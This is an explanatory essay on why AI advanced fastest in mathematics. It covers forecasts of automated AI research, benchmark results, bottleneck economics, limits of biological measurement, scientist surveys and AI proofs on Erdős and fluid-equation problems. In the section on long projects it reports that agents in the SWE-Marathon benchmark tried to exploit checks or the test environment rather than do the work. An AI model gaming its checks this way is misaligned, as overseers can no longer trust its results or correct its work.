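Greenblatt also ran his own experiments, using publicly available models and a program he had written to coordinate many agents. The agents attempted two software projects that he thought would each take people between 3 and 30 years of work. He spent an hour or two writing the initial instructions, and the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work. In one project they matched or beat a large commercial program in some respects, but their version had bugs and lacked some features. The other result was impressive but mostly worse than the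 best open-source alternative. The code in both projects was low quality, and Greenblatt had to remind the agents of their priorities and prompt them to keep going.

The same system did much worse on a task from AI research that was also easy to check but involved improving something experts had already optimized. Greenblatt tentatively judged that the agents made as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. They were bad at finding ideas, choosing between them and deciding how long to spend on each. They mostly made small adjustments, and they wasted time waiting for experiments to finish.

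Easy checking was therefore not enough to produce months of research progress. But this is only one task, and Greenblatt picked a hard one. He also did not publish the tasks, so others cannot repeat the tests. The models he used are now several generations old.

Better documented evidence came in mid-2026 from *MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR. The AI must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It can run the original and compare outputs, so the task clearly belongs in Greenblatt's top tier. About a third of the tests are hidden so that the AI cannot pass by memorizing the right outputs, and Epoch AI counts a program as solved only if the AI's version passes every test.

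One of the programs was gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines. Epoch AI thinks an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, though even the best version failed one of 2,001 tests. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led the benchmark at its release with 56%, and that every model failed on the most complex programs. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

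Some of this success may come from memorization, because the original programs are open source and their code was probably in the training data. But memorization does not seem to explain most of it, because the AI rebuilt several programs that it showed no sign of having memorized and failed on some that it had memorized.

### Which parts of AI research are easy to check

Greenblatt counts only part of current AI research as easily checked. If researchers can specify an experiment or a model design precisely, an AI can write a fast version and compare it at small scale with a slow version known to be correct. It can also build internal tools, and it can test different prompts or ways of organizing agents if there is a good benchmark that is cheap to run. Very small training experiments may qualify too, but they may not be very useful without good ideas.

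Other work is harder to classify. An AI can write automatically graded practice tasks for reinforcement learning, but it is hard to tell whether the tasks are good, and nobody is sure how much harm training on flawed ones does. Greenblatt was similarly unsure about collecting and processing data.

He does not count much of the work of speeding up a full-scale training run as easily checked, even though it looks like ordinary engineering. Testing a change can require an expensive run. Some changes also affect what the model learns, so comparing the outputs of the old and new programs will not show which is better. Choosing ideas and interpreting results raise a different problem because they depend on research taste. More computing power would make ideas easier to test, but it would not show which ones were worth testing.

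Greenblatt therefore expected AI that was strong only at easily checked software to speed up AI research moderately, until companies hit another bottleneck. His earlier estimate of a threefold speed-up was for automating all research engineering, a broader category. If the steps of research happened one after another, automating research engineering could triple the pace only if that engineering took up at least two-thirds of the time.

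AI could get around these limits in several ways. If it became extraordinarily good at easily checked tasks, it might find large improvements through small experiments alone. Greenblatt's extreme example is an AI that does such tasks a trillion times more cheaply and quickly than people but is no better than current models at anything else. He thinks this AI would still massively accelerate AI research, probably through methods researchers do not use today.

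AI could also learn to get more out of each expensive experiment. To do this better than the top human experts, it would need to match or exceed their research taste, which Greenblatt thought was at least several years away at the rate of progress he saw in April. He thought taste came mostly from pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, or from reinforcement learning in the relevant field, and that it transferred poorly between fields. He guessed that pretraining was improving two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole.

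Some later evidence suggests that taste still lags. In tests that METR published in November 2026, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

AI may not need excellent taste to be very useful. As Greenblatt understands it, a lot of current progress comes from fairly unoriginal research, and engineers with mediocre taste who worked very fast would speed that progress up considerably. With somewhat better judgment, AI systems could do months of work on a project by themselves while people supplied the ideas.

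One reader of the post doubted that this would bring distant breakthroughs much closer. The reader thought current AI mainly speeds up discoveries that the available computing power has already put within easy reach. Researchers might make two years' worth of advances in one, but an advance 15 years away would come hardly any sooner.

### The forecast for AI research

Greenblatt's experience with these tasks raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30% (perhaps 26%). Full automation meant that firing all the human researchers and programmers at the leading AI company would slow progress by only about 5%. He gave 30% to a slightly weaker milestone by the same date, at which the company would lose less by firing them than by going back to the AI of 2020. His median date for the weaker milestone was early 2031.

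He had several reasons for the change besides the possible speed-up of AI research. The projects were hard, and he had not expected AI to manage them so soon. They also gave him a real example of time horizons growing faster than exponentially. Fairly simple improvements in how agents were organized had also made a large difference, which suggested that people were not yet getting the most out of existing models.

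Greenblatt described his guesses as unstable, and his record supports this. At the start of 2025 he put the probability of full automation by the start of 2029, effectively the same deadline, at around 25%. By August, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he had roughly halved his probability of full automation within three years. His April 2026 forecast mostly returned to his estimate from the start of 2025.

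In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt considers a productivity figure that Anthropic gave for its model Mythos Preview. Taken literally, the figure would mean that AI helped the company as much as if its technical staff did four hours of work in every hour. He wrote that he would radically shorten his timelines if this were true. His private estimate of the gain in AI research labour was 1.7 times, according to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026).

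The April forecast also predates METR's November estimate that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. That estimate persuaded many people to shorten their timelines, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Long tasks that split into short ones

A commenter on Greenblatt's post objected that the long software tasks may not really be long. Suppose an unlimited supply of people work on a project in relay, each leaving after a fixed number of hours. The commenter proposed measuring a task by the shortest stint that would still let them finish it. If people could finish a year-long project in three-day stints, an AI needs only a three-day time horizon to do it.

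Rebuilding an existing program is very easy to split up this way. A newcomer can pick one failing test, run the original program to see what should happen, write the missing piece and use the other tests to check that nothing else broke, all without understanding the whole project. The objector thought the true time horizon on Greenblatt's tasks might be a few days or a week, and that for the longest tasks, the ease of splitting up the work explained more of AI's success than training did.

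If the objection is right, AI should also fail as a huge team of people with little context would, by writing messy code and making many mistakes in whatever the tests don't cover. Greenblatt saw something similar. In another of his examples, Claude wrote a C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions) almost entirely by itself. Another reader cited a comparison in which this compiler was over 100,000 times slower than a standard one.

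Large formalization projects in mathematics can be divided in the same way. Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 478* how the startup Resolution formalized the resolution of singularities, a major theorem of geometry. A researcher and several agents first wrote a 112-page plan that broke the existing proof into tiny steps. Other agents then turned the steps into about 600,000 lines of Lean in roughly a week, at an estimated cost of $135,000.

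In that case mathematicians already knew the proof. When AlphaProof Nexus attempted open problems, it often split off a lemma that contained the whole difficulty, so splitting the problem did not make it easier. Splitting up the work probably explains AI's success at formalization better than it explains AI's new proofs.

Greenblatt broadly agreed with the objection and thought a horizon of a few days was reasonably likely on the new measure. But he replied that a short horizon would matter more on this measure, because an AI that could match a team whose members each stayed for a week might already speed up AI research a lot, even if it needed far more total labour than a normal team. The size of the speedup would depend on how far AI research can be split up, which he was unsure about. The objector still took the results as evidence for shorter timelines, but expected the gains to go mainly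 to work that divides easily, and people to stay closely involved for longer.

### Long projects without checkable steps

A commenter in another online discussion objected that an easy check at the end of a project may not help much with training if the project takes months and nobody can easily check the steps along the way. AI developers would then face much the same problem as with short tasks that are hard to judge. The commenter added that long software projects tend to have vaguer goals than short ones, and so expected AI to automate coding not much earlier than skills that are harder to check. It was less clear how far this applied to mathematics.

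Suppose a project has 50 steps, and the model gets each one right 90% of the time but never repairs a mistake. It will finish the project in about 0.5% of attempts (0.9⁵⁰). Only about 4% of groups of eight attempts will include a success, so in reinforcement learning with a single pass-or-fail reward, the model will learn nothing from most groups. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents for long tasks, concludes that rewards based only on the final outcome become less informative as tasks get longer.

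Developers can sometimes reward partial progress. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* describes a set of tasks, similar to MirrorCode's, in which the AI gets credit for the share of tests its program passes, so a model that has rebuilt half of a program scores better than one that has rebuilt a tenth. In mathematics, a proof assistant can check each lemma separately. The objection is therefore weakest for formal proofs and for copies of existing software, where the original program supplies the right answers. It is stronger for new software, because someone must decide what the program should do before anyone can write tests.

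Even with automatic tests, long projects were still difficult for AI in mid-2026. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 very long tasks in software and related fields, each with several layers of automatic checks. The agents solved fewer than 30% of them. In 13.8% of attempts, they tried to exploit the checks or the test environment to avoid doing the work. A check that a model can fool is less useful for training the model and correcting its work, so large software projects could lag behind formal proofs even though a computer can check both.

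## The case that experiments, measurement and institutions set the order

Even if AI systems reasoned about cells as well as they reason about numbers, biologists would still have to wait for cells to grow. Some researchers therefore argue that the slowest step in a science limits how fast it can progress. On this view, AI progress reached mathematics first because finding and checking a proof involves no slow physical work, so success there is little help in predicting when other sciences will follow.

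### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made an argument of this kind in 1967, about computers with many processors. The processors can share some of a program's work, but the rest has to run in order, and extra processors do nothing for it. To apply this to research, let a be the share of a project's time that AI can speed up, and s the factor by which AI speeds it up. If the project used to take one unit of time, it now takes 1 − a for the part that AI doesn't affect and a/s for the rest. The overall speed-up is

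S = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

Suppose AI does its part of the work 1,000 times faster. In a field where that part used to take 95% of the time, the overall speed-up is S = 1/(0.05 + 0.00095), or about 20. In a field where it took 30%, S = 1/(0.70 + 0.0003), or about 1.4. Better AI would hardly help the second field, because a system only 10 times faster would already give a speed-up of 1.37, and an infinitely fast one would give 1.43. S can never exceed 1/(1 − a), where a is the share of the original time taken by the work AI speeds up, so a tenfold speed-up is possible only if that share is at least 90%.

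In the first field, the work that AI can't speed up used to take 5% of the time and now takes 98%, so almost any further gain has to come from shortening that work.

In mathematics, a is close to 1 for settling whether a statement is true, though not for helping people understand why.

The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another, that the project needs as many experiments as before, and that AI does not speed up the experiments themselves. Most replies to the argument reject one of these assumptions.

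### The weakest link

Economists have a more general version of this argument, in which output depends on the weakest of several essential inputs. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) traces such models to Michael Kremer's O-ring model of 1993, which Charles Jones extended in 2011. Kremer named it after the small rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. No improvement to the rest of the shuttle could have made up for that failure.

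A standard formula lets the strength of this effect vary. Suppose research combines a task that AI has made s times more productive with a task that has not changed:

Y = (a·s^ρ + (1 − a))^(1/ρ)

Here Y is output relative to its starting level, and a is the weight of the faster task. The number ρ determines how well extra work on one task can replace work on the other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is less than 1, ρ is negative, and Y can never exceed (1 − a)^(1/ρ), however large s becomes. When σ is one half, ρ is −1 and the formula is Amdahl's law.

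The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. With a = 0.95, it is about 2.7 when σ is 1/4, 20 when σ is 1/2, and 400 when σ is 2/3. If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling. A forecast based on weak links therefore depends heavily on how far scientists can replace experiments with thought, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in 2017. According to the summary in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), they found that AI could in principle replace people in generating ideas and make growth explode, but that the sectors hardest to improve would hold growth back. Later papers by the two Joneses apply the argument to research. They draw on Baumol's cost disease, in which work whose productivity does not rise tends to take up a growing share of total costs. The step that grew from 5% of a project's time to 98% is an example.

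These models assume that some hard-to-improve tasks are essential. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), for instance, assumes that some physical tasks are bottlenecks. If computing power is limited, people may keep doing such a task just because it is expensive to automate. If computing power grows without limit, human work is sure to persist only if some essential physical task can't be automated with any amount of computing power. *Bridging Distant Ideas* also describes a model with bottlenecks in which growth can still explode if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

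### What biologists can measure

At the Pujiang Innovation Forum in Shanghai on 13 September 2026, scientists from several fields discussed whether AI would soon transform other sciences as it had mathematics. Ji (2026) reported the session for the Chinese news outlet The Paper in *当数学堡垒被攻克，其他学科能否迎来AI突破时刻？*. Most of the speakers were not very surprised by the breakthroughs in mathematics, because mathematics is a self-contained system of logic that does not depend on physical reality.

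Ying Kejun, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, argued that limits on measurement severely constrain the natural sciences. Written mathematics contains nearly everything a reader needs to reason about it. A protein's structure is also fairly easy to record, because the three-dimensional coordinates of its atoms describe it. Scientists had collected a great many of these coordinates before AlphaFold, and Ying considers this the key to its success. Most of biology has no such complete description.

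Ying's example was single-cell RNA sequencing, a popular method that estimates how active each gene in a cell is at one moment. Ying said that training a model on this data is like giving it the frequency of each letter in a book instead of the text.

When several explanations fit a measurement, reasoning alone can't always identify the right one. Similarly, a count of letters can't distinguish "listen" from "silent", because both words contain the same letters. Knowing English helps by ruling out most other arrangements of those six letters. An AI that had read all of biology could likewise rule out many explanations of a measurement, but it would need another measurement to choose between the rest.

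Biological data is also uneven. Researchers have plenty on the structures of single molecules and the health of whole populations, but much less on the chain of causes that connects them through cells, tissues and organs. Zhao Yajie of Changping Laboratory said many studies linking genes to diseases find only simple statistical associations, which can't explain how the diseases arise. Zhao added that many of AI's "discoveries" in biology strike biologists as common sense.

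AlphaFold supports Ying's argument, but it also fits the idea that AI progresses first where results are easy to check. The measured structures served both as training data and as answers to check predictions against. Good measurement can therefore give an experimental science some of the easy checking that mathematics has. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the clearest AI breakthroughs so far tend to come in fields with strong existing data infrastructure, such as structural biology, rather than in those with the most sophisticated mathematical models. This is what we would expect if Ying is right, although AI developers may also choose to work where data is plentiful.

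Other speakers were more concerned with what happens after a good prediction. Qian Cheng of Suzhou Laboratory said that a material can take decades to get from theoretical design to industrial production. Graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, is still far from mature use more than 20 years after its discovery. Zhang Linfeng, who founded the AI-for-science company DP Technology, said that the feedback AI gets from the physical world is too sparse, too slow and not good enough. He wants more automated laboratories and a formal language for scientific reasoning, similar to what Lean provides for proofs. The language would have to handle probabilities, because scientific evidence is rarely conclusive.

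The speakers judged success by large effects on the wider world. Zhao said that the real "AI moment" for the life sciences would be a fall in cancer deaths by an order of magnitude, and Qian wanted AI to cut the time needed to make new materials from decades to between three and five years. Hardly any theorem that AI proved in 2026 has had effects on that scale, so part of the apparent gap between mathematics and biology comes from judging the two fields by different standards.

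### Slow and uncertain tests

Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that biomedical tests are slow and expensive, and that each gives only part of the answer. Like an unreliable proof checker, such a test can mislead when few hypotheses are true. Suppose 1 in 100 of an AI's hypotheses is true, and an experiment gives a positive result for 80% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones. After a positive result, the chance that the hypothesis is true is 0.008/(0.008 + 0.0495), or about 14%. A second positive result from an independent experiment raises the chance only to about 72%.

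If AI makes hypotheses almost free to produce, the cost of testing them matters more. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue that without new investment in testing, AI will merely move the backlog to the laboratory. They expect progress to be "highly jagged", with fields that can verify results by computer advancing faster than the rest. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) similarly says that the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

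Drug development suggests that faster early steps may not be enough. Tomašev and colleagues cite Eroom's law, the observation that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug roughly doubles every nine years, despite advances in computer-aided design and in machines that screen huge numbers of compounds. The name is "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law, which describes the exponential improvement of computer chips. One estimate puts the cost of a new drug at $2.6 billion, including the cost of tying up the money. A promising molecule can still need a decade of trials, and new drugs also have to beat a growing list of existing treatments.

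Trials need volunteers as well as money. Tomašev and colleagues point out that AI could make recruitment harder. If AI identifies treatments for increasingly specific groups of patients, fewer people will be eligible for each trial, and enrolling enough of them for a clear result may take longer.

Testing can become cheaper over time. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, and work that once took an international project is now routine. The slowest step in a science today may not be the slowest in ten years, especially if AI helps improve it.

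### What scientists do with the time they save

In *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech looked for signs of these bottlenecks in scientists' work. They combined a sample of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of over 2,600 specialized scientific models, and a survey of scientists. They matched all three to a single list of scientific tasks to compare how scientists use general and specialized models. Scientists mostly used general models for analysis, coding and writing, and specialized ones for tasks such as making predictions and generating data in a particular field.

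The survey covered 637 researchers in the US and UK. Nearly half said they used AI every day. On average, they reported saving almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. In a 40-hour week, that would mean doing the same work in 33 hours, a speed-up of about 1.2 times.

In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports that about 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages such as experiments and data collection. 41% also said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Among those who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking AI's work.

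The answers varied by field as one would expect if physical work were the bottleneck. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that nearly a quarter of all respondents said experiments or data collection held them back, and closer to a third did in the physical sciences and engineering. Mihai Codreanu, one of the study's leaders, told Gamble that researchers in computational fields can test their ideas entirely on a computer. They still need enough computing power and good data.

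The survey is good evidence that testing has become a bottleneck for many scientists, but weaker evidence about how fast science is moving. The researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may attract heavy users of AI, and the time savings are the participants' own estimates. A growing backlog shows only that ideas are arriving faster than scientists test them. Discovery may still have sped up if scientists now choose the best ideas from a longer list, but many of the new ideas may be poor. The researchers did not assess their quality, though Codreanu suspects that many are worth considering. About half of the respondents said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work.

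Records of how scientists use AI show a similar pattern. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions with Claude. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), compares the sessions with estimates of how researchers spend their time, in which data collection and data analysis each take up a little over a quarter. But collection accounted for only about 12% of sessions, while analysis made up 34% in the general-purpose versions of Claude and 48% in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Chemists and medical researchers used Claude less than their numbers would suggest, and mathematicians, statisticians and computer scientists used it more.

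Anthropic's economists, including Benjamin Jones, also estimated how much AI could increase research output. In statistics and computer science, their model gave about a twofold increase with AI's current abilities, and up to a 15- or 16-fold increase if AI automated every step that isn't physical. They present these figures as scenarios, not forecasts. Under Amdahl's formula, a 16-fold ceiling would imply that about 6% of the field's work is physical. A laboratory science would have a much lower ceiling.

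In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) surveyed academic scientists enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, and 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Scientists who sign up for such a plan probably expect more from AI than most. Their answer is also compatible with bottlenecks, since someone who expected a speed-up of only 1.2 times could have given it.

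### Organizations and open-ended research

Hospitals, companies and regulators may also have to approve or adopt a discovery before it affects anyone's life. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed of human and organizational change, more than progress in AI itself, will limit how fast AI transforms society. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and consider it transformative, but they criticize people who assume that a superintelligent AI would simply overcome these obstacles.

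Their main example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues think many people should be asking how to make testing faster, instead of stopping at that observation. For example, society could find out what keeps more testing from being done by computer, or redesign the institutions that approve drugs. If such reforms worked, the order in which sciences advance would depend partly on political choices.

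This argument is mostly about when AI's effects reach the rest of the world. It gives little reason to expect AI to be slow at solving a field's own problems. With AI's help, a biologist could learn how a disease works long before any hospital offered a treatment.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. Slow laboratory work can't explain that result, which fits better with Hilton's view. However, these tests are early, and the group plans to repeat them with better models.

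### Marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes bottlenecks seriously in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), the best-known case for optimism about the experimental sciences. Economists ask how much more a farm would produce with one more worker but no more land. Amodei similarly asks how much being smarter helps with a task when everything else stays the same.

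Amodei lists several limits on the benefit of greater intelligence. Experiments and organizations move at their own speed, data may not exist, some systems are too chaotic to predict, laws and customs restrict what people may do, and nothing can break the laws of physics. He expects these limits to matter a great deal at first, but he thinks greater intelligence will make it possible to get around many of them over time, for instance by designing new kinds of experiments.

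For biology, he guessed that powerful AI could speed up progress at least tenfold, achieving the next 50 to 100 years of advances in 5 to 10. He argued that much of the field's progress comes from a small number of discoveries, many of them tools for measuring or changing living things. A few researchers make a disproportionate share of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters. Some could also have come much earlier. Scientists had known since the 1980s about part of the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes.

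If Amodei is right, the slowest step in biology is often thinking of a better instrument or method, and AI could help with that. Ying's point about measurement would then describe biology now, and we couldn't infer from it how long that will last. Even so, for research to go ten times faster, the work that AI can't shorten must take at most a tenth of the original time. Amodei's examples show that some discoveries could have come sooner, but not that scientists could shorten nearly all the work around them.

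Kapoor and colleagues treat predictions like Amodei's as examples of a view that often ignores bottlenecks. This is a little unfair to his essay, which discusses bottlenecks at length. The two sides mainly disagree about how quickly AI can help people get around them.

### Fewer experiments

Better reasoning could also reduce the number of experiments a project needs. Suppose a scientist has 1,000 equally likely explanations, exactly one of which is correct. Testing them one at a time would take about 500 experiments on average. If each experiment instead ruled out half of the remaining explanations, 10 experiments would be enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Real experiments rarely divide the explanations so evenly, but the example shows how much choosing experiments well can reduce the number needed.

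In Amdahl's formula, running fewer experiments shrinks the part of the work that AI was assumed not to affect. In the field where AI originally affected only 30% of the time, halving the number of experiments would raise the speed-up from 1.4 to about 2.9, and cutting it by nine-tenths would raise the speed-up to about 14. The savings have a limit, because a reliable yes-or-no experiment can at best halve the number of equally likely explanations. Even a perfect reasoner would need about 10 experiments to be sure of finding the right explanation among 1,000.

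Current AI systems don't always choose experiments well. *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026) tested whether they could find the law behind a simple simulated system with three variables by deciding what to measure. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 took measurements at three or more points across a crucial range, it found the true law in all 10 trials, but getting it to measure there was difficult. Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data and run experiments where rival explanations disagree. Both habits are good, but together they can leave a region untested when all the current explanations make the same wrong prediction there. The study recommends spreading early measurements across wide gaps in the data.

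Better treatments could shorten clinical trials too, as Amodei noted. Many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so it takes many patients to distinguish a small benefit from chance. The number of patients needed is roughly proportional to 1/d², where d is the size of the effect relative to the variation between patients. A trial of a drug with twice the effect therefore needs about a quarter as many patients. A larger effect would not make rare or delayed side effects easier to detect, because researchers would still have to follow enough people for long enough.

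### Simulations and automated laboratories

Simulations may replace some physical experiments. Scientists already use them to study how drugs bind to proteins and whether new battery materials will be stable. AI agents can write and run these simulations quickly.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend using simulations to filter ideas before testing them, not to replace the tests. Many simulations are crude approximations, so a search through millions of candidates could select the ones for which the simulation is most wrong, a form of reward hacking. Existing data can also narrow down the possibilities, but it mostly shows correlations. In hospital records, for example, patients on a certain drug might live longer only because doctors give it to healthier patients.

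Robots can carry out some of the experiments that remain. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes laboratories that run around the clock on problems from battery chemistry to cancer therapies. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that robots can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that animal work is much harder to automate. Automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive.

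Robots help most when a project needs many short experiments, since a laboratory can run them side by side. They help less when each experiment takes a long time and its result determines the next one. A thousand robots could test a thousand battery materials at once, but to learn whether a battery still works after five years of ordinary use, researchers may have to wait five years or find a faster test that people trust.

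## Did mathematics come first? Forecasts and results up to December 2026

Almost everyone who forecast when AI would solve famous open problems in mathematics expected it to take much longer than it did. In one large survey, AI researchers expected AI to be able to wire a house before it could solve such problems.

### What people expected

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences, asking when AI would have an even chance of being able to do particular tasks. One task was mathematical research, which meant routinely thinking up and proving theorems good enough for top journals. In 2016 the median answer for this task was about 43 years away, or around 2060. The same people thought their own job, AI researcher, was more than 80 years from full automation. They therefore expected mathematical research to come well before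 AI research, although people may overestimate how hard their own job is to automate.

Later forecasts gave earlier dates. The median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 one. But respondents still expected mathematical research to be among the last things AI could do. In 2023 they put journal-quality theorem proving 22 years away. Their longest estimate for any of 39 tasks was 27 years, for solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. They expected AI to be able to wire a new house 10 years sooner.

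AI solved a Millennium Prize problem within three years of that survey. So far, the 2016 respondents seem to have predicted the order of mathematics and AI research correctly but greatly underestimated the pace of both. The 2023 respondents underestimated the pace of mathematics just as badly, and were probably wrong to place mathematics after a physical trade.

Around the start of 2022, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about whether AI progress would be gradual or sudden, forecast whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it at most an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky at least 16%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both had thought this unlikely, but Yudkowsky had given it about twice the probability, so the result counts modestly in his favour.

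People writing in 2025 had a better idea of the order. In a scenario by the writer L Rudolf L from early that year, AI pulls ahead in mathematics and programming, and messier work follows more slowly. In a report that September on what AI might look like in 2030, Epoch AI expected AI to be helping mathematicians turn proof sketches into formal proofs by the end of the decade. This was much too cautious, since a year later Anthropic had an AI-written formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

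Mathematicians did not generally expect it either. Before the big results, Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* described AI as "nowhere near being able to solve major open problems". Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that the models had not really solved problems that required creativity, and that contests, unlike research, draw on a finite set of known techniques. After the results came, the group theorist Xiaolei Wu wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had expected such a day, but perhaps a year later. Another contributor, Tim Santens, had considered one of the theorems "complete science fiction".

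### From the Olympiad to the unit distance problem

At the 2025 Olympiad, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, writing their proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. The contest's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's answers, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's. The results matched those of the world's best high-school students (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*), but people already knew the answers to the problems.

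The problems of Paul Erdős were a natural next step. He posed hundreds of them in papers and letters, and often offered a prize that he would pay himself. The prizes ranged from a token $10 or $25 to thousands of dollars for a problem he thought important (Quanta Magazine, 2026). The problems vary enormously in difficulty and in how much attention they have received, so an AI could score early successes on ones that few people had tried. Some of the first AI "solutions" were answers that somebody had already published, and Scientific American described the problems as a showcase for AI as a mathematical search engine.

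Original proofs followed, including the nine from AlphaProof Nexus. An AI also proved a conjecture from a separate list of unsolved research problems. The mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson had published the conjecture in 2019 and had since failed several times to prove it. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Brian had rated the problem "moderately interesting" and thought a solution could be published in an ordinary specialist journal.

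In May 2026, an AI result on the unit distance problem changed many mathematicians' minds. The problem, which Erdős posed in 1946, is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* counts AI's work on it as a significant and autonomous contribution, and as an existence proof that AI can make highly significant ones. A single success can't show how often AI manages this, which we can measure only with a list of problems fixed in advance and a count of the failures.

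It can also be hard to say who solved a problem. Epoch AI counts a problem as solved by AI only if AI unambiguously contributed the core ideas. It did not count one case in which the human collaborators said that it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between their reasoning and the AI's, and that some of the most important decisions had been human judgments.

At the start of August, AI's greatest successes in mathematics were still on Erdős's problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). A sceptic could have argued that AI was good only at this kind of self-contained puzzle. Many hard Erdős problems also remained unsolved that month. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester, selected 68 significant ones, and Epoch AI made them into a benchmark with every statement written in Lean and a fixed budget for each attempt.

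### Who proved what about fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves. Mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth or can blow up, meaning that its speed becomes infinite somewhere after a finite time. This is one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Euler equations describe a fluid without viscosity, the internal friction that damps sharp movements. Blow-up should be easier to produce without viscosity, so many mathematicians saw solving the problem for Euler as a step towards solving it for Navier–Stokes.

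It also matters whether an outside force acts on the fluid. The official prize problem allows a proof of blow-up in which the author chooses both the starting flow and a smooth outside force, but many mathematicians regard the unforced version as the real problem, as Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*.

News reports often ran together several results that appeared between September and November 2026:

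| Date | Who | Equations | Outside force | State of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September | Alpöge and Buckmaster, with AI | Euler | Smooth force | Checked in Lean |
| 7 September | A Caltech team, with a neural network | Euler | None | Evidence for blow-up |
| 8 September | OpenAI's internal model | Navier–Stokes | Smooth force | Checked in Lean |
| 20 November | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, with AI | Euler | None | Readable paper, checked in Lean |
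| 20 November | Alpöge and Buckmaster, with AI | Navier–Stokes | None | 79-page paper; a key calculation not yet public the next day |

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa devised the strategy behind the forced results, which Tao (2026) explains. They start with a flow and repeatedly add small, localized ripples at ever higher frequencies. The existing slow motion amplifies each new ripple exponentially, so that it becomes dominant just in time for the next one to be added. The ripples hardly affect the slower motion, which keeps the construction under control. Repeating this infinitely often in a finite time produces the blow-up.

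Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could do this only with a fairly rough outside force. Levent Alpöge, who later announced the Riemann proof, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University made the force smooth. Tao's post *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (2026) also describes their work as building on the earlier programme. Alpöge and Buckmaster used several models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Their collaboration was private and separate from Alpöge's job at Anthropic. After most of a year of slow progress, they had the Euler result by 15 August and had checked it in Lean a week later. They then spent about two weeks trying to understand the AI's proof and make it readable.

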